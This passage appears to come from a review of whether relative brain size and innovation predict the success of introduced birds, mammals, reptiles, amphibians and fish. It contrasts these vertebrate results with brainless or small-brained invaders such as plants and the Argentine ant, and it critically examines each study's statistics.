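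In *Behavioral innovation promotes alien bird invasions*, Wang and Liu (2021) tested directly whether innovation predicts the success of introductions. Their data covered 247 species, with 9,899 successful and 2,370 failed introductions. They predicted each species' share of successful introductions from its innovation rate, introduction effort, climate, habitat generalism, brood value and the number of other alien groups already present, allowing for relatedness among species.

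Innovation rate was the second most important predictor, after introduction effort. New feeding techniques mattered somewhat more than new foods, as expected if problem-solving is what helps. Brood value and habitat generalism, which had been good predictors in the earlier models, had no significant effect.

But Wang and Liu also compared innovation rate with brain size in the 144 introduced species for which they had both measures, and found essentially no correlation (r = −0.046). The correlation was even closer to zero for technical innovations alone (r = −0.005). With 144 species, the 95% confidence interval for the overall correlation is roughly −0.21 to 0.12.

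This is a serious problem for the causal chain proposed in 2005. If large brains help birds establish by making them more innovative, larger-brained introduced birds should be more innovative. The indirect effect of brain size on success is the product of the two links in the chain, so it can't be large if the first link is close to zero. With a correlation of 0.12 between brain size and innovation, even a perfect link between innovation and success would give an indirect effect of only 0.12, far below 0.43.

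There are several ways the two results might both be right:

- Innovation counts for single species are very noisy. The database Wang and Liu drew on covers 8,645 species, and 7,397 of them have no recorded innovations at all. Averaging over a family removes much of this noise, so a real link could show up among families and vanish among species.
- Wang and Liu used the total number of reported innovations, and research effort was not among their predictors. Uncorrected totals may measure how closely people watch a bird more than how inventive it is.
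- They don't say whether they corrected brain size for body mass. If they did not, swans and geese would count as large-brained, although their brains are small for their bodies.

None of these explanations fully resolves the problem with the causal chain, and the second also weakens Wang and Liu's main result. If the counts are too crude to show a link with brain size, it is unclear what they were measuring when they predicted success. Wang and Liu's counts come from journals covering most of the world, so some of the link they found could be due to success leading to innovation. The New Zealand pairs don't have this problem, because those counts came only from the birds' native regions.

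Wang and Liu also measure success differently from the earlier studies. About 81% of their introductions succeeded, compared with 38% in the 2005 study. They took their data from the atlas by Dyer and colleagues, which records where alien populations occur. A species with populations in many places may therefore be counted as succeeding many times, even if it spread to some of those places from others.

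Brain size and innovation rate may predict establishment for partly different reasons. Large brains might help birds avoid predators or choose better nest sites, and neither ability would appear in records of feeding innovations. A model that included relative brain size, corrected innovation counts and introduction effort for the same 144 species would help to show whether their effects are separate. There is decent evidence that each predicts establishment, but much weaker evidence that one affects establishment through the other.

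### Parrots in the United States

Parrots are a natural group to test for the same pattern because they have large brains and people have released many of them. By May 2023, birdwatchers had reported 73 species of introduced parrots in the contiguous United States, 25 of which were breeding. In *Patterns and Factors Influencing Parrot (Order: Psittaciformes) Success*, Dickinson, Young and colleagues (2023) tested whether the breeding species had larger brains for their size.

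There was no sign that introduced parrot species with larger brains for their body size were more likely to breed (p = 0.341). The fitted lines predict a brain of about 7.0 g for a 300 g parrot of a breeding species and about 7.3 g for one of a non-breeding species. Body mass made no difference either. The only significant predictor was how long ago people had first introduced the species.

This is weak evidence against the general link. Nine of the 25 breeding species, six of them from a single genus, had no brain measurement, which left only 16 to compare. Dickinson and colleagues call the model cursory because it leaves out the number of birds released, local temperature and reproductive rate. The study also compared parrots only with other parrots. If every species in a sample has a large brain, cognition may help all of them without explaining why some do better.

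The result does count against explaining each parrot's success by its intelligence. Dickinson and colleagues' own test did not support their suggestion that cognitive ability is perhaps the most critical reason introduced parrots have done so well. Cockatoos are especially hard to explain this way, because Goffin's cockatoo can invent tools to solve problems, yet the cockatoo family has been poor at establishing itself in the United States.

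### The place of release

Redding and colleagues (2019) found in *Location-level processes drive the establishment of alien bird populations worldwide* that the place where people release a bird matters more to whether it establishes a population than properties of the species, such as brain size. Blackburn and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, add that location came first only when its many characteristics were counted together. The number of birds released still explained more than any other single variable.

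In Vall-llosera's model, the success of introductions differed considerably between countries, even after accounting for brain size, habitat generalism, brood value and release size. The odds of success were about 5.6 times as high in a country one standard deviation more favourable than average. An increase of one unit in relative brain size multiplied the odds by about 1.7. Success also varied a good deal between species for reasons the model did not capture, with a difference of one standard deviation multiplying the odds by about 3.8.

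So relative brain size can influence whether introduced birds establish and still be a poor predictor of any single introduction. *What makes a successful alien introduction?*, an account of the research behind the 2019 study, illustrates the puzzle with the starling, which established in New Zealand, and the robin, which did not. The starling has a larger relative brain than the robin, but so do the two owls that failed to establish.

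An introduced bird may be able to find food without taking it from other species. Vall-llosera studied the red-billed leiothrix, an Asian songbird that has invaded the Collserola forest reserve near Barcelona. It met little resistance from native birds, apparently because few of them had similar habits. One native species that did have similar habits declined as the leiothrix spread, presumably because of competition. The leiothrix therefore seems to have succeeded mainly by using resources that other birds had left unused, and partly by displacing native birds. Studies that record only whether a population survives cannot distinguish between using spare resources and displacing other species.

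### Which birds people moved

People decided which bird species to move and where to take them, and their reasons changed over time. Dyer, Cassey and colleagues (2017) traced this history in *The Global Distribution and Drivers of Alien Bird Species Richness*, using 3,661 first introductions of a species to a country between 1500 and 2000.

The earliest quarter of these introductions happened between 1500 and 1903, mostly after 1850. Acclimatisation societies, which existed to introduce species they thought useful, drove much of this activity and were especially common in British territories. They favoured game, so ducks, pheasants and pigeons were the families with the most introduced species. The birds came disproportionately from Europe, and the countries that received them were more likely to belong to the British Empire.

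The most recent quarter of introductions took only 17 years, from 1983 to 2000. By then a country's wealth predicted how many species arrived there, but its colonial past did not. Parrots, finches and starlings had become prominent because many of the new arrivals were cage birds that had escaped or been released by their owners.

This history limits how far the tests of brain size apply. The 2002 study excluded introductions after 1975, so it missed much of the recent trade in cage birds. Half of all known bird introductions took place after 1956. Older data also include many European birds that colonists took to other temperate countries, and these are among the birds ornithologists have studied most. In a worldwide comparison using uncorrected innovation counts, these birds could score high on both innovation and introduction success because of where they came from. Sol and Lefebvre avoided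 this problem by pairing birds from the same continent.

The pet trade is another complication. People buy parrots partly for their intelligence, and international traders moved more than 16 million parrots between 1975 and 2016. More pets mean more escapes and releases, so a clever species could establish more often even if its intelligence gave it no advantage in the wild. Cognition would then contribute to its expansion only by attracting buyers.

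In the introduction studies, the advantage of large-brained birds appears after people have released them in a new country. Whether these birds are also more likely to reach new places on their own is a separate question. *Predictable evolution towards larger brains in birds colonizing oceanic islands* found that bird families with large brains were no more likely to have species living on oceanic islands.

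### From establishing to spreading

These tests mainly concern establishment, and none compares how far large-brained and small-brained birds extended their range afterward. Brain size may relate differently to spread than to establishment, because the descendants of introduced birds grow up with the local foods and predators.

The house sparrow has five times as many recorded innovations as the tree sparrow and spread much further in North America. This is consistent with inventive birds spreading further, but it is only one pair of species, and competition between the two may explain the difference instead.

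## Introduced mammals, reptiles, amphibians and fish

The bird studies share much of their data and many of their researchers, so studies of other vertebrates are a useful check. If cognition helps introduced birds survive, it should also help introduced mammals, and perhaps reptiles, amphibians and fish. Relative brain size predicts establishment in mammals. The evidence is weaker for reptiles and amphibians, and the main test on fish found no link.

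### Mammals

Sol and colleagues tested mammals in 2008. They took most of their introductions from *Introduced Mammals of the World*, a compilation by John Long, and kept only those with a record of how many animals people had released. This gave them 513 introductions of 100 species. They had brain measurements for 66 of the species, covering 443 or 446 introductions (the paper gives both figures). The animals established a population in 343 of these, about 77%, twice the rate in the 2005 study of birds.

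The researchers compared each species' brain size, after allowing for body mass, with that of other species in its order, so a rat was compared with other rodents. This avoids the errors that come from fitting one line for brain mass against body mass across groups as different as monkeys and insect-eaters. The brain measurements were also consistent. Among 407 species with measurements from more than one source, 93% of the variation in relative brain mass was between species, and 7% was between measurements of the same species.

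Species with larger relative brain sizes established more often (p = 0.029), after allowing for region and relatedness. The result was still significant, but only just (p = 0.045), when Sol and colleagues left out both *Cervus*, the deer genus that people had introduced most often, and species introduced only once. They then added ten other variables and dropped those that made no clear difference. In the final model, the coefficients were 1.94 (standard error 0.64) for relative brain size, 0.94 for the number of animals released, and 0.29 for habitat generalism, which was only marginally significant (p = 0.078).

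The coefficient for brain size can't be compared directly with the smaller 0.526 for birds, because the two studies used different units. The mammal study used one unit of log brain mass, but the paper does not give the base of the logarithm. A brain one and a half times as heavy as expected would multiply the odds of success by about 1.4 if the logarithms are base-10, and by about 2.2 if they are natural. The estimate for birds is between these, at about 1.7 for a brain of roughly that size. For a mammal with an average chance of success, such a brain would raise the chance from 77% to between 82% and 88%.

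The roughly 440 introductions provide less evidence than 440 independent cases would, because every introduction of a given species has the same value for relative brain size. In the simplest model, the test of brain size had about 41 degrees of freedom, so it provided about as much evidence as a test on forty independent species.

### Relative and absolute brain size

Neither absolute brain size (p = 0.84) nor body mass (p = 0.73) predicted establishment in mammals. Absolute brain size is the relevant measure if intelligence means total computing capacity. Red deer and brown rats have both established populations in many parts of the world, although a red deer's brain is more than a hundred times as heavy as a brown rat's.

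One explanation is that what matters is how much brain an animal has beyond what it needs to run its body, which is the usual reason for correcting for body size. If so, total capacity is the wrong measure, and a small animal with a relatively large brain may be better prepared for a new place than a much larger animal with more neurons.

Absolute brain size is a poor test of total capacity among mammals because it mostly reflects body size. In Sol and colleagues' data, body mass accounted for 93% of the variation in brain mass, after allowing for relatedness. Large mammals need more food and usually breed slowly, and either could cancel the benefit of extra neurons. Comparing mammals of the same body mass would be fairer, but it couldn't separate the effects of absolute and relative brain size, because the species with the heavier brain would also have the larger brain for its body.

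The result is therefore compatible with greater total cognitive capacity helping mammals colonize new areas when species of similar size are compared, but it does not support the broader claim that species with more neurons are generally better colonists.

The contrast matters because researchers disagree about which measure best reflects cognition. Absolute brain size predicted test performance better in primates, while relative brain size did so in carnivores. If absolute size is the right measure for mammals in general, this study found no link between cognition and establishment. However, Sol and colleagues had a reason to favour relative size before they saw the mammal data, because they had already used it for birds, so they were not simply choosing whichever measure gave a significant result.

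### Mammals that breed quickly

Capellini and colleagues found that breeding output predicted success in introduced mammals. Among 149 species, those with larger litters were more likely to establish, and there was weaker evidence that a long reproductive life also helped. Among the 74 species that established, those with larger litters, and probably those with more frequent litters, were more likely to spread. Species introduced to more places did better at both stages.

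Sol and colleagues had found no effect of fecundity (coefficient 0.08, standard error 0.17). They may disagree with Capellini and colleagues because the two studies measured different things. Sol and colleagues counted offspring per year, so a species with one litter of six scored the same as a species with three litters of two. Capellini and colleagues entered litter size and litter frequency separately, and they scored whole species instead of single releases.

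The direction of Capellini and colleagues' results is more believable than the size. They report that each extra day of reproductive life raised a species' probability of establishing by 1.8%. That can't be right, because reproductive lifespans differ by thousands of days among mammals. Their figure of 3.8% for each extra offspring in a litter may have the same problem.

Their models did not include brain size, so they don't directly contradict the 2008 result. Breeding output could still distort that result, because brain size and reproduction are closely connected in mammals. In a 2021 comparison of marsupials, *Testing hypotheses of marsupial brain size variation*, litter size was the only one of 16 variables that significantly predicted brain size. According to the study, differences in reproduction may produce misleading correlations between brain size and behaviour or ecology in placental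 mammals, the group that includes most introduced mammals.

The most likely distortion would hide an advantage of large brains. Large-brained mammals tend to have few young at a time, so if large litters help a species establish, large-brained species are at a disadvantage. Sol and colleagues' estimates fit this only loosely. The coefficient for brain size was 2.25 in the model with fecundity and the other variables, and 1.94 after they dropped some variables, a difference well within the margin of error. Brain size still had an effect when they allowed for breeding rate.

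Capellini and colleagues also studied spread, which is closer than establishment to what people usually mean by expansion. They found that traits related to how many young a female produces predict spread. Sol and colleagues did not test whether brain size does. A population can cover a continent because each generation is larger than the last, even if no individual is more inclined than its relatives to seek new ground.

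People also tend to move species that produce many offspring. Street, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2023), in *Human activities favour prolific life histories in both traded and introduced vertebrates*, compared 312 mammal species in the US live-animal trade with 206 that were not. The traded species had larger and more frequent litters and longer reproductive lives. Among the traded species, those that people had introduced somewhere had even larger litters and even longer reproductive lives. Introductions therefore provide the least evidence about mammals such as apes and dolphins, which have large brains and usually bear one offspring at a time.

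### Climate and numbers released

*Distance to native climatic niche margins explains establishment success of alien mammals* (Broennimann, Petitpierre and colleagues, 2021) has the largest of these mammal datasets, with 979 introductions of 173 species, again from Long's compilation. Of these introductions, 787 (80%) succeeded. The researchers tested whether mammals do better in climates like those of their native range. They worked out the range of climates in which each species naturally lives, then measured how far each release site's climate lay inside or outside that range. A site on the edge scores 0, a site as far inside as possible scores 1, and a site outside has a negative score.

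All the predictors are on a common scale, so each coefficient gives the effect of a change of one standard deviation. The coefficient was 0.56 for the number of animals released (95% interval 0.15 to 1.00) and 0.31 for climate match (0.01 to 0.55). Species with large native ranges did worse (−0.43). Broennimann and colleagues suspect that this is partly an artefact, because geographic barriers may keep some species out of climates they could tolerate, making them look more specialised than they are.

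Even a leading predictor like climate match makes only a moderate difference in the raw counts. About 82–84% of introductions succeeded inside the native climate range, compared with 73–77% outside it. These rates are ranges because they are calculated from the paper's figures for failed introductions, which are slightly inconsistent. The true effect could be larger, because about 88% of the introductions were deliberate and people probably avoided releasing animals where the climate was plainly wrong. Accidental introductions that failed also mostly went unnoticed.

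Broennimann and colleagues mention brain size as a trait that earlier researchers had studied, but they did not include it in their models. So their finding that climate and the number of animals released matter does not refute the effect of brain size, which Sol and colleagues found in 2008 after allowing for the number released.

The role of climate is less settled, because Sol and colleagues accounted for it only crudely, through their checks on home region and habitat. They could not have detected from those checks whether people happened to release large-brained mammals in better-matched climates. There is no obvious reason why people would have done so, but nobody has tested brain size, litter size, release numbers and a detailed measure of climate in a single model of mammal introductions.

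### Reptiles and amphibians

Reptiles and amphibians have smaller forebrains than birds and mammals, and biologists generally consider their behaviour less complex. In *Smart Moves*, Amiel, Tingley and Shine (2011) asked whether relative brain size still predicts which introduced species establish populations. They were a separate team from the one that studied birds and mammals, and they used a different compilation of introductions, by Fred Kraus. They had brain and body masses for 149 species, 72 of which people had introduced somewhere. Those 72 species accounted for 561 introductions, 332 of reptiles and 229 of amphibians.

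They calculated relative brain size, adjusting for each order much as Sol and colleagues had done. Their model accounted for relatedness and for introduction effort, measured as the number of separate attempts to introduce a species to an area. It also let the effect of brain size differ among seven regions of the world. Larger relative brain size was associated with greater success in six of the seven regions, with slopes from 0.28 in the Palearctic (Europe, North Africa and most of Asia) to 3.3 in sub-Saharan Africa. In Australasia, species with relatively smaller brains did better (slope −1.4).

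This evidence is weaker than the count of six regions out of seven suggests. In three of the six (Oceania, sub-Saharan Africa and tropical Asia), the true slope could easily be zero. Sub-Saharan Africa and tropical Asia had the steepest slopes apart from Central and South America, but sub-Saharan Africa had only two recorded failures and tropical Asia had one. With so few failures, one species with an unusual brain could determine the result.

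The seven slopes also look less independent than they should. For each region, the model estimated a baseline (the chance of success for a species with an average brain) and a slope (the effect of brain size). Regions with higher baselines always have higher slopes, and a straight line predicts every slope from its baseline to within about 0.1. Models like this often produce such a pattern when the data are too sparse to estimate each region's slope separately. If that happened here, the negative slope in Australasia may partly reflect the low success rate there. Amiel and colleagues' main p-value (0.018) is for a test of whether the regions differ, so it does not show that the average slope is above zero.

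The comparison of families is more persuasive. Amiel and colleagues estimated how well each of 16 families established, given the number of introduction attempts and the regions involved. Families with larger average relative brain sizes did better (coefficient 1.2, standard error 0.29), even after allowing for differences between orders. Sixteen families is a small sample, but the estimate is about four times its standard error and doesn't depend on the slopes for individual regions.

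Amiel and colleagues suggest that Australasia is an exception because resources are scarce there, so the energy a large brain needs outweighs its benefits. They point out that rodents and birds that colonised Australia long ago evolved to have fewer young, which would also save energy. However, they proposed this explanation after seeing the result, and it needs to be tested in other places where food is scarce.

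Even if the link is real, it may not be due to cognition. Amiel and colleagues doubt that extra brain tissue gives a frog the same cognitive benefits as it gives a crow, and suggest it may instead improve the senses or control of movement. A lizard that sees a snake sooner or catches insects more accurately is more likely to survive in a new place, whether or not it learns faster. The same explanation could apply to birds and mammals, but for birds, records of innovation also link success more directly to new behaviour.

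### Frogs, toads and the circumstances of release

*Introduction pathway and climate trump ecology and life history* (Rago, While and Uller 2012) used the same compilation to compare many possible reasons why frogs and toads become established. It counted each combination of a species and a country, state or island as one case. One analysis covered 385 cases and 85 species, and the other covered 408 cases and 99 species.

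The best predictors of success were a good climate match and deliberate introduction. Deliberate introductions probably did better because they tend to involve more animals, repeated attempts and suitable sites. Frogs and toads also did better on islands and closer to their native range. Species with free-living tadpoles did worse than those whose young hatch as small adults, perhaps because tadpoles need suitable water. This was the only species trait with a detectable effect, and the effect appeared only in the smaller dataset.

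Rago and colleagues left out brain size because data were missing for most of the species. It could still account for some of the variation in success among frog and toad species, but their model left little of that variation unexplained. An omitted trait that made some species much better colonists would appear in the model as unexplained differences between species, genera and families. One standard deviation of these differences combined multiplied the odds of success by about 2.2 in the smaller dataset and 2.6 in the larger one, compared with more than five for unexplained differences between places.

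Allen, Street and Capellini (2017), in *Fast life history traits promote invasion success in amphibians and reptiles*, give more weight to species' traits. Like Capellini and colleagues, they recorded a single outcome for each species, which makes the circumstances of any one release less important. Among 59 introduced amphibians, smaller species and those that laid more eggs were more likely to establish. Among 111 introduced reptiles, species that laid eggs more often were more likely to establish. Amphibians that spread tended to mature early, and reptiles that spread tended to have short reproductive lives, but these results are tentative because only 11 species in each group had spread.

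Fast breeding seems to help introduced mammals, reptiles and amphibians, but not birds. Allen and colleagues suggest that birds differ because they live unusually long for their size and may be better at exploring and learning. Long life seems the better explanation, because mammals, like birds, have much larger brains than reptiles of the same size, yet fast breeding seems to help mammals as it does reptiles.

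### Fish

Results on birds had led biologists to suggest that large brains might help all vertebrates establish. Practical Fishkeeping's *Brain size not important for invasive species* describes how the ecologist John Drake tested this idea in fish in 2007. Relative brain size had no detectable effect on establishment in 133 introductions of 17 species. A second analysis, which used a smaller dataset but included all 39 species for which Drake had data, also found no link.

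Fish that produced more offspring were less likely to establish, the opposite of what classic theory predicts. According to the University of Georgia's *Ecologist unlocks more of the mystery surrounding invasive species*, species that bear live young or guard their eggs did better across 126 introductions of 14 species than those that leave their eggs unguarded. Drake suggested that parental investment may matter more than the number of eggs. A fish that guards a few hundred eggs may leave more surviving young than one that scatters thousands.

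The sample was probably too small to detect an effect of brain size like the one in birds. If half the 133 introductions succeeded and all were independent, the standard error would be about 0.17. Drake would then have had roughly an 85% chance of finding a significant effect if the coefficient for one standard deviation of relative brain size were the same in fish as in birds.

But there were only 17 species, and they presumably differed in many ways besides brain size. If those differences were as large as among the birds in Vall-llosera's model, the standard error would be about 0.37, and the estimate would have to exceed about 0.72 to be significant. If brain size mattered as much in fish as in birds, that would happen only about 30% of the time. The analysis of 39 species would have had at best slightly more than a one in three chance of detecting the effect. Drake would therefore probably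 have missed it.

Fish brains are also harder to summarise in one number per species. McCallum, Capelle and Balshine (2014) explain that, unlike mammals and birds, fish keep producing new neurons across much of the brain as adults and never fully stop growing. Brain size can also change after an introduction. *Experimental translocations to low predation lead to non-parallel increases* compared guppies from a Trinidadian river with populations descended from guppies that people had moved from it to streams with fewer predators. At two of the four new sites, the guppies' brains were about 12% heavier for their body length than those of the source population. At the third there was no change, and at the fourth the increase was too small to be sure of. Males' brains were also about 21% heavier than females' for their length. A species average therefore depends on which fish were weighed, and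 the resulting error makes any real effect harder to detect.

The result on parental care also rests on few species, and species in the same family tend to be alike in whether they give care. Cichlids guard their young, for example, while most carps and minnows do not. Other studies do support the result. In *Invasive species trait-based risk assessment for non-native freshwater fishes*, the 36 introduced species that had established in Singapore generally produced fewer eggs and gave more care than the 24 that had failed. *Species traits predict stream-fish invaders in an Appalachian (USA) river basin* found that fish that spawn in nests were more likely to colonise new streams. Parental care is the best-supported behavioural advantage in introduced fish, but it is not evidence for the cognitive buffer hypothesis, because a fish can guard its eggs without learning anything new.

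### The four tests compared

The tests on mammals and on reptiles and amphibians agree with those on birds, although a different team did the work on reptiles and amphibians. This agreement makes it less likely that the link in birds is due to something specific to them, such as the many failed releases of game birds. It is weaker evidence about cognition, because none of the tests outside birds included innovation records or any other direct measure of behaviour. The coefficients in the rows below can't be compared with each other because the studies measured relative brain size on different scales.

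| Group | Study | Species | Introductions | Effect of relative brain size on establishment | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Global study of 2005 | 196 | 646 | Positive (coefficient 0.526) | Number released, habitat generalism, relatedness |
| Mammals | Sol and colleagues | 66 | 443 or 446 | Positive (coefficient 1.94, standard error 0.64) | Number released, habitat generalism, region, relatedness; eight other variables tested and dropped |
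| Reptiles and amphibians | Amiel and colleagues | 72 | 561 | Positive in six of seven regions, clearly so in three; negative in Australasia | Number of introduction attempts, region, relatedness |
| Fish | Drake, as described by Practical Fishkeeping | 17 | 133 | None detected; sample probably too small | Data included region, body mass, brood size and parental care; no mention of numbers released |

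## Successful invaders with tiny brains or none

The tests described so far compared birds with birds, mammals with mammals and so on, but most introduced species are plants or invertebrates. Plants have no brains, so nobody can calculate relative brain size across all life. The best available comparison is a rough one between broad groups.

The counts come from the IPBES assessment of 2023. IPBES's *Invasive alien species data on trends and impacts*, a factsheet on that assessment, reports more than 37,000 alien species established around the world, of which more than 3,500 are invasive, with documented harm to nature. The factsheet gives the number of invasive species in each group and their share of the established ones, and dividing one by the other gives roughly how many have established:

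| Group | Established alien species (approximate) | Invasive species | Share that is invasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants | 17,700 | 1,061 | 6% |
| Invertebrates | 8,400 | 1,852 | 22% |
| Vertebrates | 3,300 | 461 | 14% |
| Microbes, including fungi | 1,300 | 141 | 11% |

The rows add up to only about 31,000, so the group figures evidently leave some species out.

Invertebrates have the highest share by a wide margin, and microbes come close to vertebrates despite having no nervous system. If cognition were the main cause of expansion across all life, vertebrates should have the highest share. The low figure for plants is the only one that fits that explanation.

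### Why these shares are not a clean test

The shares cover only established species, so they exclude failed introductions. They concern spread and harm, unlike most of the vertebrate studies.

The counts also depend on how much research has been done. Seebens, Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Biological invasions*, updated the assessment's counts and found that the places with the most recorded alien species are also the places with the most studies. Vertebrates and plants are much better covered than other groups, and IPBES's *IAS knowledge gaps* (2024) lists microbes and invertebrates as the main gaps. Only 38 alien species of bacteria and protozoans have been recorded worldwide, which must be far below the true number.

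The 22% figure for invertebrates could easily be too high because of poor recording. Botanists list harmless garden plants that seed themselves on waste ground, but a small beetle may be recorded only when it starts killing trees. If most harmless invertebrates go unnoticed, the true share is lower, though nobody knows by how much. Even for mammals, the number of established species ranges from 197 to 368 depending on the database.

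Acclimatisation societies deliberately shipped birds, mammals and plants, whereas many invertebrates arrived by accident. The same insect species can arrive in cargo many times without anyone recording it. Introduction effort was one of the best predictors of success in birds, but it is unknown for most insects.

Vertebrates come out ahead by other measures. Seebens and colleagues list 6,795 established alien insects, which is under 1% of the million or so described insect species. The equivalent figure for mammals is 3–6%. Vertebrates also make up 51% of the invasive species that have wiped out a native species somewhere, against 32% for invertebrates. IPBES counts at least 218 such invaders in total, which works out to roughly a quarter of invasive vertebrates and about 4% of invasive invertebrates. The difference could reflect cognition, but it could equally reflect large predators reaching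 islands where the prey had no defences. The brown tree snake destroyed nearly all of Guam's native forest birds, and there is no reason to think intelligence was the cause.

### The hundred worst invaders

*100 of the World's Worst Invasive Alien Species* (Lowe, Browne and colleagues, 2000), a well-known list published by the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), contains 36 plants, 26 invertebrates, 14 mammals, eight fish, five fungi, three micro-organisms, three birds, three amphibians and two reptiles. The plants, fungi and micro-organisms, 44 of the hundred, have no nervous system. Two of the invertebrates, a comb jelly and a seastar, have nerves but no brain.

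The list still has 44 entries without nervous systems after its only replacement, because a floating fern took the place of rinderpest, a cattle virus that vets had eradicated. According to the Global Invasive Species Database's *100 of the World's Worst Invasive Alien Species*, more than 650 invasion biologists took part in the 2013 survey that chose the fern.

Lowe and colleagues chose species partly to illustrate different problems and allowed only one per genus, so the list is neither a ranking nor a random sample. Mammals make up 14% of the list but only about 1% of established alien species. That difference, along with the macaque among the 14 mammals, might suggest that brains matter. But the 14 also include the goat, the rabbit and the house mouse, and the list has no crows or parrots. The list still shows that a species doesn't need a large brain to become a serious invader.

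Five of the hundred are ants, and biologists know a good deal about how one of them spread.

### The Argentine ant

The Argentine ant is a small species native to the land along the Paraná and its tributaries in South America. In their 2024 review, *The Argentine ant, Linepithema humile*, Angulo, Guénard and colleagues report records from 59 countries outside its native range, with outdoor populations in 40.

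The Argentine ant doesn't spread far on its own. Its queens mate inside the nest and then walk to a new site nearby with some of the workers, a process called budding, whereas young queens of many other ant species fly off to mate and found nests elsewhere. Trade has carried the Argentine ant much farther, through at least seven separate introductions from South America and many later introductions from one invaded region to another. But transport doesn't guarantee that the ant will establish itself outdoors. In 19 of the 59 countries, people have found it only indoors or in quarantine.

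How Argentine ants fare after arrival depends on which other ants they fight. Ants recognise nestmates by chemicals on their bodies' surface. In South America, Argentine ants from neighbouring nests often tolerate each other, but they fight ants from nests beyond a limit somewhere between 50 metres and 6 km away. Introduced populations descend from few founders and vary little genetically, so their chemicals are alike, and ants from nests hundreds of kilometres apart treat each other as nestmates. Biologists call such a network of nests a supercolony. Ants from the largest supercolonies in Europe, California, Japan, Australia, New Zealand and Hawaii don't fight each other even when researchers bring them together. They still fight ants from smaller supercolonies, sometimes in the same region.

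Workers that are not dying in fights with neighbours can gather food, so the population grows. Each nest has many queens, which start laying within days of mating. BGCI's *Organism alert Argentine ant* (2026) reports that development to adulthood takes about 74 days. Every spring the workers kill up to 90% of the mature queens, apparently sparing the more productive ones. This lowers the levels of the chemicals that stop new queens from developing, and new queens replace the dead ones.

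In one Californian citrus orchard, researchers estimated that more than 250,000 workers foraged on each tree every day. Food moves quickly between nests. In a 1968 experiment, radioactive sugar water spread through almost all of an 81-tree grove in three days.

Argentine ants usually outcompete native ants because there are more of them. Ant species that find food quickly are often poor at defending it, but Argentine ants do both well. A single Argentine ant generally loses a fight with a single native ant because it is small. Small groups of Argentine ants tend to retreat, but in large groups, several workers attack one opponent together and spray it with a chemical that also summons more nestmates.

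The Argentine ant doesn't succeed everywhere. Some native ants, such as *Iridomyrmex rufoniger* in Australia, are aggressive enough to withstand its invasion. In a few places it has lived beside native species for more than ten years without dominating them. It also needs moisture and can't tolerate great heat, and one population in northern California shrank after a four-year drought.

### Individual learning and colony coordination

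Individual Argentine ants do learn. A worker that has fought a stranger is more aggressive in later encounters, and the effect can last up to a week. Workers also differ in how much they explore, and Hui and Pinter-Wollman found in 2014 that this variation helps a colony choose a nest faster and more accurately.

Most of the ants' success with food, however, comes from coordination between workers. In 1989 Goss and colleagues connected an Argentine ant nest to food by a bridge with a short branch and a long one. The ants used both at first, laying a chemical trail as they walked. Those on the short branch got back sooner, so its trail built up faster and attracted more ants, which strengthened it further. Soon nearly all the ants took the short branch, although no ant needed to compare the two.

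An Argentine ant colony can find the shortest path, which is arguably a considerable cognitive capacity if the colony is the unit of comparison. This capacity is relevant to foraging but explains the invasion less well, because many of the native ants that lose to the Argentine ant also recruit nestmates along trails. Supercolonies are distinctive because their members don't distinguish unrelated ants from relatives, which is hard to count as a gain in cognition.

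Comparisons within a species also suggest that the size of the cooperating group matters more than its members' abilities. Argentine ants presumably have much the same brains in South America as in California, but only the introduced populations form supercolonies spanning continents. The odorous house ant of North America lives in small single nests in natural habitats and in supercolonies in cities. *Behavioral assays reveal mechanisms of supercolony formation in odorous house ants* (Buczkowski, Wang and Craig, 2023) calls supercolonies perhaps the most important factor in the success of invasive ants. However, a supercolony's size is partly a measure of how far the ants have already spread, so some correlation with success is inevitable.

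Argentine ants also show that the drive to take resources can rise without any change in ability. They guard aphids from predators and drink the sugary honeydew that aphids produce. Workers deprived of sugar become less active and less aggressive, while a good supply makes colonies grow and workers more active. A colony that controls more honeydew therefore has more workers, and more active ones, to find and take other food.

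### Ants, mammals and livestock by weight

Ants together weigh roughly as much as all wild mammals, and total weight is a crude guide to how much a group of animals consumes. Schultheiss and colleagues estimated in 2022 that there are about 20 quadrillion ants, containing about 12 million tonnes of carbon. They extrapolated from samples covering about 26,800 square metres of leaf litter. In *Improving estimates of global ant biomass and abundance*, Fayle and Klimes (2022) stress how uncertain the number of ants had been until then. *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods*, a 2023 synthesis, implies a similar figure, about 20 million tonnes of dry mass, around half of which would be carbon.

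The synthesis estimates the total dry mass of land arthropods (insects, spiders, mites and their relatives) at about 300 million tonnes, roughly ten times the mass of wild mammals and about equal to that of humans and livestock combined. Soil microbes weigh about a hundred times as much as land arthropods.

Estimates for mammals usually use live weight, which includes water. In 2023 Greenspoon and colleagues estimated about 390 million tonnes of humans, 630 million of livestock, 40 million of wild marine mammals and 20 million of wild land mammals. Santini and colleagues dispute the last figure, using local population densities to estimate 55 million tonnes for just 158 species. In *Reply to Santini et al* (2024), Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues answer that this method gives unreasonably large populations, with ten species making up about 85% of the total. Even at 55 million tonnes,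 wild land mammals would weigh about a seventh as much as people.

Livestock outweigh humans in total, even though humans are the obvious case of cognition leading to dominance. Cattle, pigs and sheep are so numerous because people breed, feed and move them, and their own problem-solving contributes very little to their numbers.

The total for ants also combines more than 14,000 known species, so a large total doesn't mean that any single ant species uses as much as we do.

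### Several routes to expansion

Cognition is one of several ways a species can expand, and breeding fast is another. Water hyacinth, which has invaded more than 50 countries, can double its population in as little as 12 days, and breeding output also predicted spread in introduced mammals. In a fruit fly experiment described by Szabo and colleagues, flies from a population introduced to Chile in the 1970s laid more eggs than flies from their native Europe, but were no better at learning to avoid a bitter-tasting place to lay them. The experiment tested only one kind of learning, so the Chilean flies could still be better at others.

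Some species succeed partly because they tolerate conditions that would kill their competitors. The walking catfish can go for months without food and cross land between ponds. Others depend heavily on people. The Asian tiger mosquito, for example, travels in rainwater inside used tyres that people ship.

A species can have several of these advantages at once. The green crab, also on the IUCN list, tolerates a wide range of temperatures and salt levels, breeds prolifically and has a long larval stage. In tests, it also learned to find buried mussels faster than the native blue crab did. Learning may well help it, but with so many other advantages we can't tell how much.

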